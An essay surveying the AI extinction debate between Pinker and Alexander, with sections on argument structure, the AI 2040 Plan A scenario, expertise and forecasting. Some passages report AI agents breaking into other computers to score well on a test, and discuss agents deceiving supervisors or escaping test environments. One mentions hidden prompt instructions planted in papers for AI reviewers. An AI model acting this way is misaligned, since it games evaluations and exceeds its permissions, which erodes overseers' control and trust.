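IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese summary of Pinker's letter, reports his argument that stories like the paperclip maximizer confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. In his view, people have that desire because of how they evolved, and nobody needs to build it into a machine. In *Enlightenment Now*, he had also found it odd to imagine an AI brilliant enough to take over the world but too stupid to understand what people had asked for.

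The usual answer is that an AI does not need to love power to seek it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) repeats Bostrom's point that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to keep running and to gather resources. A machine could also know exactly what people wanted and still pursue a different goal that it learned in training.

In the Hugging Face attack, a small example of the harm AI can do, the agents broke into other computers to find ways to do well on a test, and nothing suggests that they wanted to rule anybody. But they also didn't try to kill anyone, and Pinker finds the step from cheating on a test to exterminating humanity absurd. The disagreement is about whether training will produce machines that pursue a goal so stubbornly that people can't correct them, and neither definitions of intelligence nor a single security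 breach is enough to settle that.

Pinker and Alexander are closer on policy than their tone suggests. Pinker admitted he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight. Alexander wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. A government could do much of what both recommend without deciding who is right about extinction.

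Writers have not settled how to treat numerical estimates of the risk. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), a long rejoinder published on 23 November, points out that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at one in five in one post and one in three in another, without giving dates. Hubinger's 10%, by comparison, covered one decade. Four days later, on Shermer's podcast episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026), Pinker was asked where such precise-sounding estimates come from. They come largely from judgement, since there are no past cases to count. But calling the risk "preposterous" is also a judgement about probability, and a very confident one. An estimate of one in five might be badly wrong in either direction, while calling the chance negligible requires an argument strong enough to rule out nearly every way it could happen.

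### What the two sides disagree about

Steven Pinker complained in 2023 that people who worry about AI start with a couple of assumptions and keep adding doubtful ones. Marginal Revolution reprinted the passage in *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) partly test Pinker's claim in *Why They Disagree*. They used several AI models to break down the arguments that guests made on Lex Fridman's long-running interview podcast. For each conclusion, the models listed the premises and labelled each one as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value. Two people checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers.

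Across all subjects, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises, compared with 5.47 for optimistic ones. If every premise had a 90% chance of being true and each argument needed all of its premises, the pessimistic conclusions would have about a 54% chance of being right and the optimistic ones about 56%. The calculation is crude, because some arguments reach their conclusion by several independent routes. Even so, the gap is far too small to support the idea that only pessimists rely on long chains of assumptions. About three-quarters of all conclusions also depended on at least one unstated premise.

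The study found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic. When the models paired each pessimistic conclusion with each optimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same speaker, the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of pairs. The figure was 37% for jobs and 26% for AI's effect on human relationships. Optimists and pessimists about jobs can often both be right, because AI may destroy some jobs and create others, but this is less often possible with extinction.

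Writers who disagreed about AI risk seldom did so because their values differed. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer and an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist and a pessimist, agreed that extinction would be unacceptable and agreed about what current AI can do, but differed over how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expected every breakthrough to spread quickly and everyone to have an AI assistant that filters out attacks, much as a spam filter blocks junk email. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require enormously complex software to stay free of errors for a century or more.

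The results come from one podcast, whose host chooses the guests, and the models sometimes had to guess at unstated premises. But the pattern fits Pinker and Alexander, neither of whom wants humanity to die out. It also suggests that readers of such exchanges can look for the forecast or causal claim on which the two sides disagree. Agreement may still be slow. Koçak and colleagues mention an earlier project in which small groups of opposing experts worked together for months and hardly changed their views.

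### The hopeful writers

People who write hopefully about AI also disagree with one another. Writers in the progress movement want faster economic growth and more scientific discovery, and many of them write newsletters, such as James Pethokoukis's *Faster, Please!*. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in 2022, partly as a reaction against effective altruism. Its supporters think technology should advance as fast as possible. "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), by the investor Marc Andreessen, argued similarly that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented.

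That argument describes a real harm. If AI would bring a cure forward by five years, a five-year pause would let people die whom the cure could have saved. But the calculation changes if going faster raises the chance of extinction, because extinction would kill those people along with everyone else and leave no later generation to benefit. The case for speed therefore depends on the risk being very small, which is what the two sides dispute.

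In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, tried to get around this dispute by proposing "d/acc", in which the d stands mainly for defensive. He argued that people should speed up technologies that make it easier to protect themselves than to attack others, such as secure software and better defences against disease. The distinction is useful but not always clear, since an AI that finds flaws in software helps both those who repair them and those who exploit them. Weiss-Blatt lists Buterin, one of the best-known optimists about technology, among the funders of MIRI, which has produced some of the most pessimistic research on AI.

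Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, now works at OpenAI but says his posts reflect only his own views. In *Iron Makes Iron*, from November 2026, he concedes that people who fear AI that improves itself "have gotten an awful lot about AI right so far". He agrees that no amount of progress is worth giving up human control of AI companies. However, he fears that alarm will lead governments to restrict the ordinary use of AI to improve AI, or to block progress in medicine. He compares this with the climate movement, parts of which, in his view, moved from opposing carbon emissions to opposing energy use and growth. OpenAI would benefit from lighter rules, but a law would still have to distinguish between using AI as a tool and letting it run its own development.

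### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published a hopeful scenario called "AI 2040: Plan A". In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander calls it a wish list rather than another prediction. The scenario starts from a situation like the one in AI 2027, but from then on the United States makes only good decisions while every other country pursues its own interests. The story runs year by year to 2040 and has more than a dozen supplements on how the details would work. Alexander wrote some of it, though less than for AI 2027, and is not listed as an author.

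The main idea is an agreement between the United States and China that works even if each expects the other to cheat. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments would tell these firms to supply only licensed customers and would send inspectors to check. They would trace chips already in use through sales records and data centres' huge electricity use. The chips would then go into licensed data centres where each side could monitor what the other was doing. Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

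The group estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. If there were 10 million, 150,000 would still be missing. The group's plan is based on the worst case, in which one side has hidden these chips and is using them to train a military AI. The group calculates that such a project would take more than a decade to produce an AI powerful enough to give that side a decisive advantage.

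Plan A also treats going too slowly as dangerous. Agreements between rivals tend to collapse, as the nuclear deal with Iran did, and chips and software keep improving until a small laboratory could train a dangerous AI. So the plan uses the agreement to develop AI at a moderate pace over a decade or two.

This partly answers Weiss-Blatt, because inspectors who watch chip factories and data centres have less need to watch researchers. But it works only while dangerous AI needs large data centres. Alexander acknowledges that completely stopping the spread of cheap computing power could take measures that look authoritarian. The plan is meant to finish before they are needed. If it ran late, governments would face the choice that Weiss-Blatt fears.

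Pethokoukis (2026), whose general outlook is much more cheerful, argued in *Superintelligence soon* that the economic case is weak even for readers who accept the technological one. He adapted an old courtroom principle that a jury may disregard all the testimony of a witness who has lied about one important fact. He suggested that readers can likewise treat a whole scenario as absurd if one of its key premises is plainly absurd.

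The economic doubt matters for any recommendation that relies on an AI boom. But the courtroom principle is too sweeping, because it concerns witnesses who lie, and an honest forecaster who is wrong about growth can still be right about chips. A better test is whether each recommendation would still make sense if the disputed premise were false. An agreement to inspect data centres, for example, might be worth having even if AI made the economy grow only slightly faster.

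Kokotajlo gave Alexander several reasons for publishing Plan A, and the one Alexander remembered best was that it sets a minimum standard. When a politician proposes banning data centres or scrapping safety rules, voters can ask where that would lead and whether the result would be as good as Plan A. A hopeful scenario can be useful for this comparison even if it is unlikely. It would mislead only readers who mistook the good decisions in it for predictions.

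### Hope and fear together

Many of these writers are both hopeful and frightened. Someone who sees a 20% chance of extinction and an 80% chance of a far better world has reason to feel strongly about both. Both outcomes depend on AI becoming extremely powerful, so a sceptic who thinks it will be an ordinary technology has less reason for hope or fear.

This also helps explain why people can move from hope to fear without changing most of their beliefs, as Yudkowsky did after his years among the Extropians. Religious ideas about the end of the world also mix hope and fear. Early Christians expected God to destroy the world in which they suffered and create a perfect one. AI 2027 mixes the two in both of its endings. In one, people get cures for most diseases and an end to poverty before the AI kills them. In the happier one, superintelligence is controlled by a small committee that could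 rule as dictators.

Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) argues that every increase in understanding gives people more power both to improve the world and to damage it, so an optimist has to think about safety as well as benefits. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter making a similar appeal. They began by saying that AI could help create "a dramatically better future", then warned that it might improve faster than people could control it, and asked the US government to help develop the means to slow it down if necessary.

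The letter did not mention extinction. Zvi Mowshowitz would have preferred more explicit wording, but in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* he thought the omission helped the letter succeed, because people could sign without accepting any particular view of the danger. Coxon's thread two months later was much blunter and reached the general public. A moderate letter may be better for gathering signatures and a frightening thread better for getting attention, though two cases are too few to establish a rule.

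### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Korman's complaint is one version of a common argument, that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harm AI is already doing. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the argument step by step. In their version, such warnings increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate the policy debate, allow companies to keep the discussion on the future, and lead politicians to legislate for AI that does not yet exist. As a result, bias, misinformation and loss of privacy get less attention.

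The paper found the first step poorly supported. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but there is no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because it could have increased both investment and worry. More money could also pay for work on both present and future problems. One author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so a reader might look for evidence from other sources.

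In a study published in the journal PNAS in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of immediate harm or as beneficial. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harm. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harm than about extinction.

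This is good evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry to divide between subjects. It is weaker evidence about institutions, since extinction could still crowd out other subjects in a parliament with limited time or a newspaper with limited space. An experiment with a few headlines also cannot show what happens to people who read about extinction every week for years.

### Does fear make people give up?

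In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker objected that constant warnings make people despair. *A Detailed Critique of One Section*, a reply to the book's chapter on existential threats, quotes his evidence. In a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looked so grim that people had to focus on themselves and those they love. The critique answers that writers on existential risk have thought about this problem, and that some stress how good the future could be if people act.

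The survey can't show that warnings caused the despair. Gloomy people may be more inclined to agree with both statements. Someone can also look after their family and still vote for a treaty.

Experiments on frightening messages are more relevant, although many deal with health. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from 248 samples, with 27,372 participants in total. On average, frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions or behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical person who received such a message was further in that direction than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was larger when the message also told people what they could do, and when it asked for a single action instead of a lasting change of habit. The team found no conditions in which fear backfired.

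The results may not apply fully to writing about AI, because a reader of AI 2027 can't switch off a data centre the way a smoker can stop smoking. Still, they suggest that a frightening article should end with something its readers can do. Many stories about superintelligence end with everyone dead, whereas Carl Sagan's article on nuclear winter ended by urging readers to write to Reagan and Andropov.

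### The pull of a good story

The good-story bias that Bostrom described affects which dangers people think about at all. In his 2002 paper, he asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly dies out, with no warning and nothing to replace it. Such a film would have no heroes or struggle. If people judge the future partly by the stories they know, they will underrate dangers that make bad stories.

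In the AI 2027 passage that Pinker quotes, the AI releases a dozen biological weapons, waits until almost everyone is infected, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones then hunt down survivors in bunkers. These details make the story good and memorable, but each one also makes that exact sequence less likely. A reader can reject the spray and the drones without rejecting the general claim that an AI might kill people on purpose.

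Kaplan's remark about films expresses a similar suspicion and deserves the same care. A danger's resemblance to a film is a reason to check whether people overrate it, but the danger may still be real. Hopeful writers have the opposite problem. Plan A has inspectors checking chip factories for years, which would make a dull film, so readers may find it less believable than AI 2027 for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

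### Violence and responsibility

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Some critics blamed writers who warn of extinction, especially Yudkowsky, who had written in Time magazine in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Showing that an article caused the attack would require evidence of what the attacker had read and why he acted.

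Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, invited critics to make their case. In *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs*, he said the attacker agreed with campaigners like himself about the danger of AI, and he called the attack lawless. John Alioto, an independent AI engineer, argued in Shapira's *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* that Yudkowsky's words were violent rhetoric and had helped create the situation.

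Shapira replied that neither he nor the movement's leaders called for lawless violence. He said they wanted governments to agree on a treaty and to use force only as a last resort against those who broke it, as with any strictly enforced law. A state enforcing a treaty is clearly different from a man with a petrol bomb. But Shapira's defence fits Yudkowsky's article less well, because the article also called for action against countries that had never signed the treaty and so could not have broken it.

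## How a non-expert's contribution can be judged

Most people who read the exchange between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander knew less about AI than either of them. These readers can't repeat an AI company's experiments, and few could say whether an engineered virus could reach everyone on Earth, but they still have to decide how much to believe. Philosophers have suggested ways to do this, online forums have built systems for picking out good work, and forecasters check their predictions against what happens. All of these methods are harder to apply to a prediction of extinction than to most other claims.

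### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two specialists who contradict each other. The novice can't judge the subject itself but can look at five things: how well each specialist answers the other's arguments, how many other experts agree with each, how qualified judges have assessed them (for example, by awarding a degree), what interests and biases they have, and how often they have been right before.

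Goldman didn't expect novices to follow technical arguments, but he thought that if one specialist rebuts every point and the other leaves several unanswered, a novice has some reason to think the first knows more. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that this test mostly identifies the better debater, and that a well-prepared debater will outperform any genuine expert who lacks debating skill. The objection has less force for written exchanges, because readers can check whether Alexander dealt with each of Pinker's points, though they still can't tell from this whether his answers were right.

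Counting the experts on each side seems easier, but Goldman showed that extra supporters may add nothing. Suppose a novice gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. An expert then endorses it, and the novice thinks this expert is four times as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one. The odds become 1 to 1, or 50%. What a second expert's agreement adds depends on this ratio:

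new odds = old odds × P(second agrees | first agrees, claim true) ÷ P(second agrees | first agrees, claim false)

If the second expert is just as reliable and worked the answer out separately, the ratio is 4 again and the chance rises to 80%. If the second is a disciple who repeats whatever the first one says, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 50%, no matter how many disciples are added.

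Many people who fear AI learned the argument from the same few writers, chiefly Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, so a hundred worried LessWrong users are not a hundred separate pieces of evidence. Geoffrey Hinton's agreement adds more, because he had spent decades in academic AI before he began warning about it. Goldman also gives some weight to people who hear an argument from someone else, look hard for flaws and end up agreeing. But Levy points out that scientists constantly rely on one another, and that telling healthy reliance from herd behaviour takes inside knowledge of the field.

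Credentials are easy to look up. Levy discusses a ranking by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson that runs from a first degree through a doctorate and active research to major prizes. By that measure Hinton, with a Nobel prize, outranks nearly everyone, and Yudkowsky doesn't appear at all. But the ranking only helps a novice who knows which field to look in, and no university awards degrees in the question of whether superintelligence would kill people. Long disputes also tend to have people with impressive credentials on both sides. For example, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences helped those who cast doubt on climate science.

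A contributor's interests can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a review of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies funded by drug companies. In the argument over AI, however, almost everyone has something at stake. Singal, in *Will AI Kill You?*, notes that Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, has more reason than anybody to oppose alarm about AI. People who work for safety groups have the opposite interest. Checking for bias therefore lowers a reader's trust in both sides and seldom shows which is right. Singal, who discloses that he donates to effective altruism and knows people in the movement, also warns against treating oddness as bias. The unconventional private lives of some rationalists, for example, are not evidence about AI.

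Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of expertise. His example is a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Hardly anyone alive in 2000 could work out whether it would happen, but on the day everyone in the city will be able to see whether it does. Astronomers who keep getting such predictions right show their knowledge even to people who don't understand the calculations. A prediction of human extinction can't be confirmed this way, because nobody would be left to check it.

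Levy concludes that people use such checks mainly to extend their existing trust to new sources, and that applying them properly in lasting disputes takes expertise. He would rather get people to trust better sources in the first place. That is sensible advice about vaccines or the climate, where there is a large, established field. There is no such field for extinction by AI, so readers have little besides imperfect checks to rely on. These can still expose a bad source, such as a writer who never answers objections or who hides a financial interest.

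### What outsiders know

Degrees are a poor guide to what someone can contribute. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) proposed separating specialists from everyone else, whether or not the specialists have certificates. Its best-known example is the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, who knew things about their flocks that mattered to government scientists studying radioactive fallout. By the same reasoning, a scientist who comments on someone else's specialism does so as a member of the public.

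Collins and Evans describe two levels above having no expertise. People with "interactional" expertise know enough to hold an interesting conversation with specialists about their work. People with "contributory" expertise can do the work themselves. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of online notes on the pair's later scheme, lists some lower levels. The lowest is "beer-mat knowledge", such as knowing how a bishop moves, which doesn't make anyone a chess player. Above it come popular understanding and then "primary source knowledge", gained from reading a field's own papers. Someone who has only read the papers may not know which of them specialists take seriously. Self-taught bloggers often reach this level. It is risky because they can cite real research and still give a misleading picture of the field.

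How much a person needs to know depends on what they are trying to do. To criticise the mathematics behind AI 2027 in detail, titotal needed contributory expertise in computer modelling. Walter Wagner needed far less to ask whether a collider was safe, because he left the answer to others.

Collins and Evans also observe that researchers at the centre of a dispute hear every counter-argument and are slow to become certain, whereas scientists one step removed get a simplified account and make up their minds sooner. Readers can treat this as a warning sign, because a blogger who sounds surer than the researchers may just be further from the research. Politicians, however, often have to decide before the researchers agree, so they need a way to identify experts while the dispute is still going on.

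The scheme works less well on extinction by AI. A reviewer in American Scientist objected that it suits problems where one field is clearly relevant, but not those where several compete. Collins and Evans admitted that they had almost nothing to say about which fields count, beyond easy cases such as astronomy and astrology. Machine learning, virology, computer security, economics and philosophy are all arguably relevant. Someone who thinks the danger is mainly a technical problem will look for different experts from someone who thinks it mainly depends on how companies and governments behave.

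### Experts outside their field

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) describes experts who pass judgement in a field where they lack the evidence or the skills, such as Linus Pauling, who won Nobel prizes for chemistry and for peace, then told the public that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Trespassing is hard to avoid on what Ballantyne calls "hybridized" questions, which need evidence or skills from more than one field. One of his examples is the question of what killed the dinosaurs, which geologists, palaeontologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study.

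The question of whether AI will kill humans draws on several fields. An AI researcher may know how a model learns but not how a disease spreads, while a virologist may know the reverse. Everyone who gives a single figure for the risk, including Hinton and Pinker, is therefore making some judgments outside their expertise.

Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer. The first is that the other field has nothing relevant to add, but dismissing a field usually takes some knowledge of it. The second is that the trespasser's own evidence settles the matter, which is hard to believe while well-informed people still disagree. The third is that skills carry over from one field to another. Self-taught writers rely most on this third defence, citing skills such as rational thinking, forecasting or making apps go viral.

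Experiments suggest that skills carry over to new situations, but not far. In one that Ballantyne describes, schoolboys in Cincinnati shot BB guns at an underwater target, some having first learned how water bends light. When the researchers changed the target's depth, those boys adjusted with fewer shots than the others. But child street sellers in Brazil who did sums easily while selling peanuts couldn't solve similar ones on paper at school. People also apply skills where they don't belong. When researchers told pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three-quarters gave a number.

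Readers can distinguish the skills a non-expert brings to a new subject from the knowledge they lack about it. An equation has the same mathematical properties whether it describes a fluid or an AI, so titotal's training in physics carried over well. Tomas Pueyo's experience with viral apps helped him understand exponential growth, but not how deadly a virus was. A good election forecaster may know how to weigh evidence and still not know what a neural network will do.

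Ballantyne doesn't want people to stay in their own fields. He separates investigating a question, which anyone may do, from holding a confident opinion on it. Outsiders can also make conditional claims, such as "if the virologists are right about this, then that follows", and he suggests working with someone from the other field. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that outsiders have the relevant skills more often than most philosophers think, but also need a sense of whom to defer to, and how much. Readers can look for signs of this, such as whether an outsider says which steps come from specialists and whether any specialists read the draft.

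### Reviewers, voters and gatekeepers

Peer reviewers are good at noticing missing methods, ignored earlier work and conclusions that go beyond the data. An editor can then refuse to publish until the author fixes the problem, which no blog commenter can do. But a paper usually has only a few reviewers, and they may all come from one field, which is a serious weakness when the paper covers several. The process also depends on reviewers reading the work. Transformer reports that ICML, a major machine-learning conference, has condemned the use of ChatGPT for reviews and banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get a good review from an AI.

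Forum votes are a fast way to judge a contribution. On LessWrong, votes from users with more karma count for more, so established members have the most influence over what others see. Voting weeds out unclear and careless posts, and comments often expose factual mistakes within hours. But people also vote for what they agree with, for gossip about famous people and for authors they recognise. LessWrong has partly separated agreement from quality by letting users vote on each separately for comments. A post with 100 points is probably not ten times as good as one with ten, because it may have reached the front page on a quiet day.

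Since 2019 LessWrong has also held a yearly review, in which members nominate, criticise and vote on posts that are at least a year old. By then the excitement has passed and some claims can be checked against events. The delay can be very useful, as the later reassessment of "Seeing the Smoke" showed for the pandemic. But the voters are still LessWrong users, who may share the same blind spots, and a year is too short to test most claims about superintelligence.

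The Alignment Forum is a more selective offshoot of LessWrong for technical work on AI safety. According to Transformer, new members must win "significant trust" from existing ones, for instance by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong. A job in the field is not enough. The rule is fair to people without degrees and keeps out newcomers who repeat the basics, but it also means that members admit people whose thinking they already like. In Goldman's terms, agreement among members is weaker evidence than it looks because they chose one another.

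### Posts written by AI

Until chatbots could write one, a long and fluent post showed at least that somebody had spent time on it. LessWrong's moderators received many submissions from new users who had let an AI do most of the writing, and some of those users believed that a chatbot had helped them make a great discovery. The moderators did not have time to check every such post.

In March 2025 the moderators told users not to submit AI text with little or no editing. People could use AI as an assistant if they added significant value of their own, checked the facts and vouched for the result. The moderators suggested spending at least a minute on every 50 words, or 20 minutes for a 1,000-word post.

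The rule makes a person responsible for each claim, so readers know whom to blame for a false one. It is hard to enforce, because moderators have to guess from the style. Someone who hides the signs of AI writing well can get past them, and they may reject a newcomer with a sound idea but poor English. The rule saves readers time, but they still have to judge which of the remaining posts are right.

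### Prizes, bounties and bets

Prizes can attract people who would otherwise never write about a subject. In 2023 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered $225,000 for essays that might change its mind about AI, including when it would arrive and how dangerous it would be. One of the two first prizes went to an essay that used interest rates to argue against very powerful AI arriving soon. People who expect to be rich or dead in a few years have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them higher interest rates, and rates were not high enough to suggest that investors expected such AI soon. The contest paid people to disagree with the funder, but the funder also chose the winners, and an entrant who wants the money will write what the judges are likely to find persuasive.

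Bounties suit a narrow range of criticism. The AI 2027 team paid titotal $500 for finding specific mistakes that both sides could recognise. It is much harder to offer a bounty for showing that a whole approach is misguided, because the person paying would have to agree.

A bet forces both sides to say exactly what they expect. In 1980 Paul Ehrlich, co-author of *The Population Bomb*, and two colleagues bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become scarcer and so more expensive over the next ten years. After inflation, all five became cheaper, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. The bet held Ehrlich to account for a vague and frightening forecast, which no reviewer had done. But it covered only one decade, and later researchers found that Ehrlich would have won in most ten-year periods of the twentieth century. Metal prices are also a poor measure of whether people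 will starve.

People can bet on the end of the world if the pessimist is paid first, because nobody could collect afterwards. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not destroyed the world by the start of 2030. But the deal is also a 13-year loan at about 5.5% interest on top of inflation, and someone who wanted to borrow at that rate might accept it without any fear of AI. The stakes are also too small to reveal much about how likely either man thinks extinction is.

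### Scoring a forecast

Single bets depend heavily on luck, so researchers prefer to score many forecasts. The usual method is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

A forecast's score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and a forecast of 30% scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If it doesn't happen, the same forecasts score 0.64 and 0.09. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is higher than that would have done better by answering 50% every time.

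The scoring rule rewards honesty because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better. Exaggerating to 100% gives 0.30, and retreating to 50% gives 0.25.

A forecast can be scored only if its question has a clear answer. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, describes trying out an AI forecaster on a project to end the common cold. The writer had to replace "will it succeed?" with whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The AI put the chance at 7% and warned that nobody measures colds well enough to be sure of the result. Many popular warnings, such as "AI will change everything", are too vague to score.

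### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

Whether humanity will go extinct by 2100 is a question with a clear answer, but people can score forecasts of it only if humanity survives. In that case, the lowest forecast always wins, and someone who said 0% gets a perfect score however great the danger was. The collider physicists faced a version of this problem when they tried to use the Earth's survival as evidence of safety.

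One event could hardly show which forecaster was more accurate. If humanity survives, a forecast of 6% gets a Brier score of 0.0036 and a forecast of 1% gets 0.0001, a smaller difference than one ordinary election question would produce. To tell whether the true risk is nearer 1% or 6%, a researcher would want to observe something like a hundred similar planets and count how many lost their populations.

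People therefore look at nearer predictions. To see what these can show, it helps to split the risk from AI into steps:

P(extinction by AI) = P(superintelligence) × P(people lose control of it, if it exists) × P(everyone dies, if they do)

A worried forecaster might put the three steps at 50%, 20% and 50%, for a combined probability of 5%, while a calm one might put them at 50%, 2% and 5%, for 0.05%. Predictions about test scores or company revenue mostly bear on the first step, the arrival of superintelligence. If AI advances so fast that both forecasters come to consider that step certain, their combined probabilities double to 10% and 0.1%, which are still a hundred times apart.

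Some nearer predictions bear on the second step, such as how often AI agents will break out of test environments or deceive the people supervising them. A forecaster who expected the attack on Hugging Face deserves credit. But those agents were much weaker than a superintelligence, and someone could predict their behavior correctly and still be wrong about a superintelligence. The last step has no small version. We would learn something about how bad things can get from a disaster that killed a million people, but little about whether anyone would survive a worse one.

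### Who forecasts well

In the best-known research on expert forecasting, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 specialists in politics and economics over about two decades. On average they did little better than chance, no better than well-informed people from other fields, and worse than simple statistical rules. Those who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who combined several. The more famous experts also tended to be less accurate, perhaps because people get invited on television for telling bold, simple stories, which also do well online.

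In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' guesses, and that experts have much the same biases as everyone else. That seems too strong as a general rule, because Goldman's astronomers and car mechanics know more than laypeople. Feedback probably explains the difference. A mechanic learns the same day whether the engine starts, while a pundit can make vague predictions for years without learning whether they were right. Specialists in extinction risk get no more feedback on their predictions than bloggers do.

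In tournaments funded by the US government from 2011, Tetlock and colleagues identified "superforecasters", people whose past predictions had been unusually accurate. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study found that they could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Many were amateurs in the subjects they forecast. Their success is the best evidence that people without credentials can be worth listening to, but they achieved it mainly on questions that were resolved within a year or so.

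### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, Tetlock and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in AI, biology, nuclear war and other risks to give probabilities for a long list of events, including human extinction. Participants first answered alone, then discussed the questions in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists, and then in mixed teams. The organisers paid for persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. Since nobody could score the distant questions, they also rewarded participants for predicting what other groups of forecasters would say. This encourages participants to think carefully about other people's reasons, but it measures agreement and can't show whether the forecasts are correct.

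The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The specialists for each named cause are those who worked on that risk.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
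| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by engineered diseases | 0.01% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters and the specialists argued for months and hardly changed their views. There are problems with trusting either the superforecasters for their record or the specialists for their knowledge. The superforecasters had earned their reputation on short-term questions. Many of the specialists had probably chosen to work on these dangers because they already thought them serious, and 42% of the specialists had been to an effective altruism meeting, so in Goldman's terms they were not fully independent of one another.

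In 2025 the institute scored the questions that already had answers. Neither group was clearly more accurate overall. Both had badly underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. Across four tests of AI ability, the superforecasters had given an average chance of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and the specialists 24.6%. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the specialists 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July 2025. Those two forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible.

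This gives some reason to doubt the superforecasters' low figure for extinction by AI, because it may have rested partly on the belief that powerful AI was far off. But it doesn't show that the specialists' 3% was right. The institute found no clear connection between participants' accuracy on the early questions and their views on extinction.

### How each group did on AI progress

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared forecasts from several groups with 18 months of events. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters, for example, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had passed that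 by July.

Todd also checked his own forecasts. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and critics accused him of repeating company hype. He forecast that AI models would score 32% on one difficult mathematics test by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters probably underestimated AI progress because they expected little change, which is usually wise in politics, where most things stay roughly as they are for a year.

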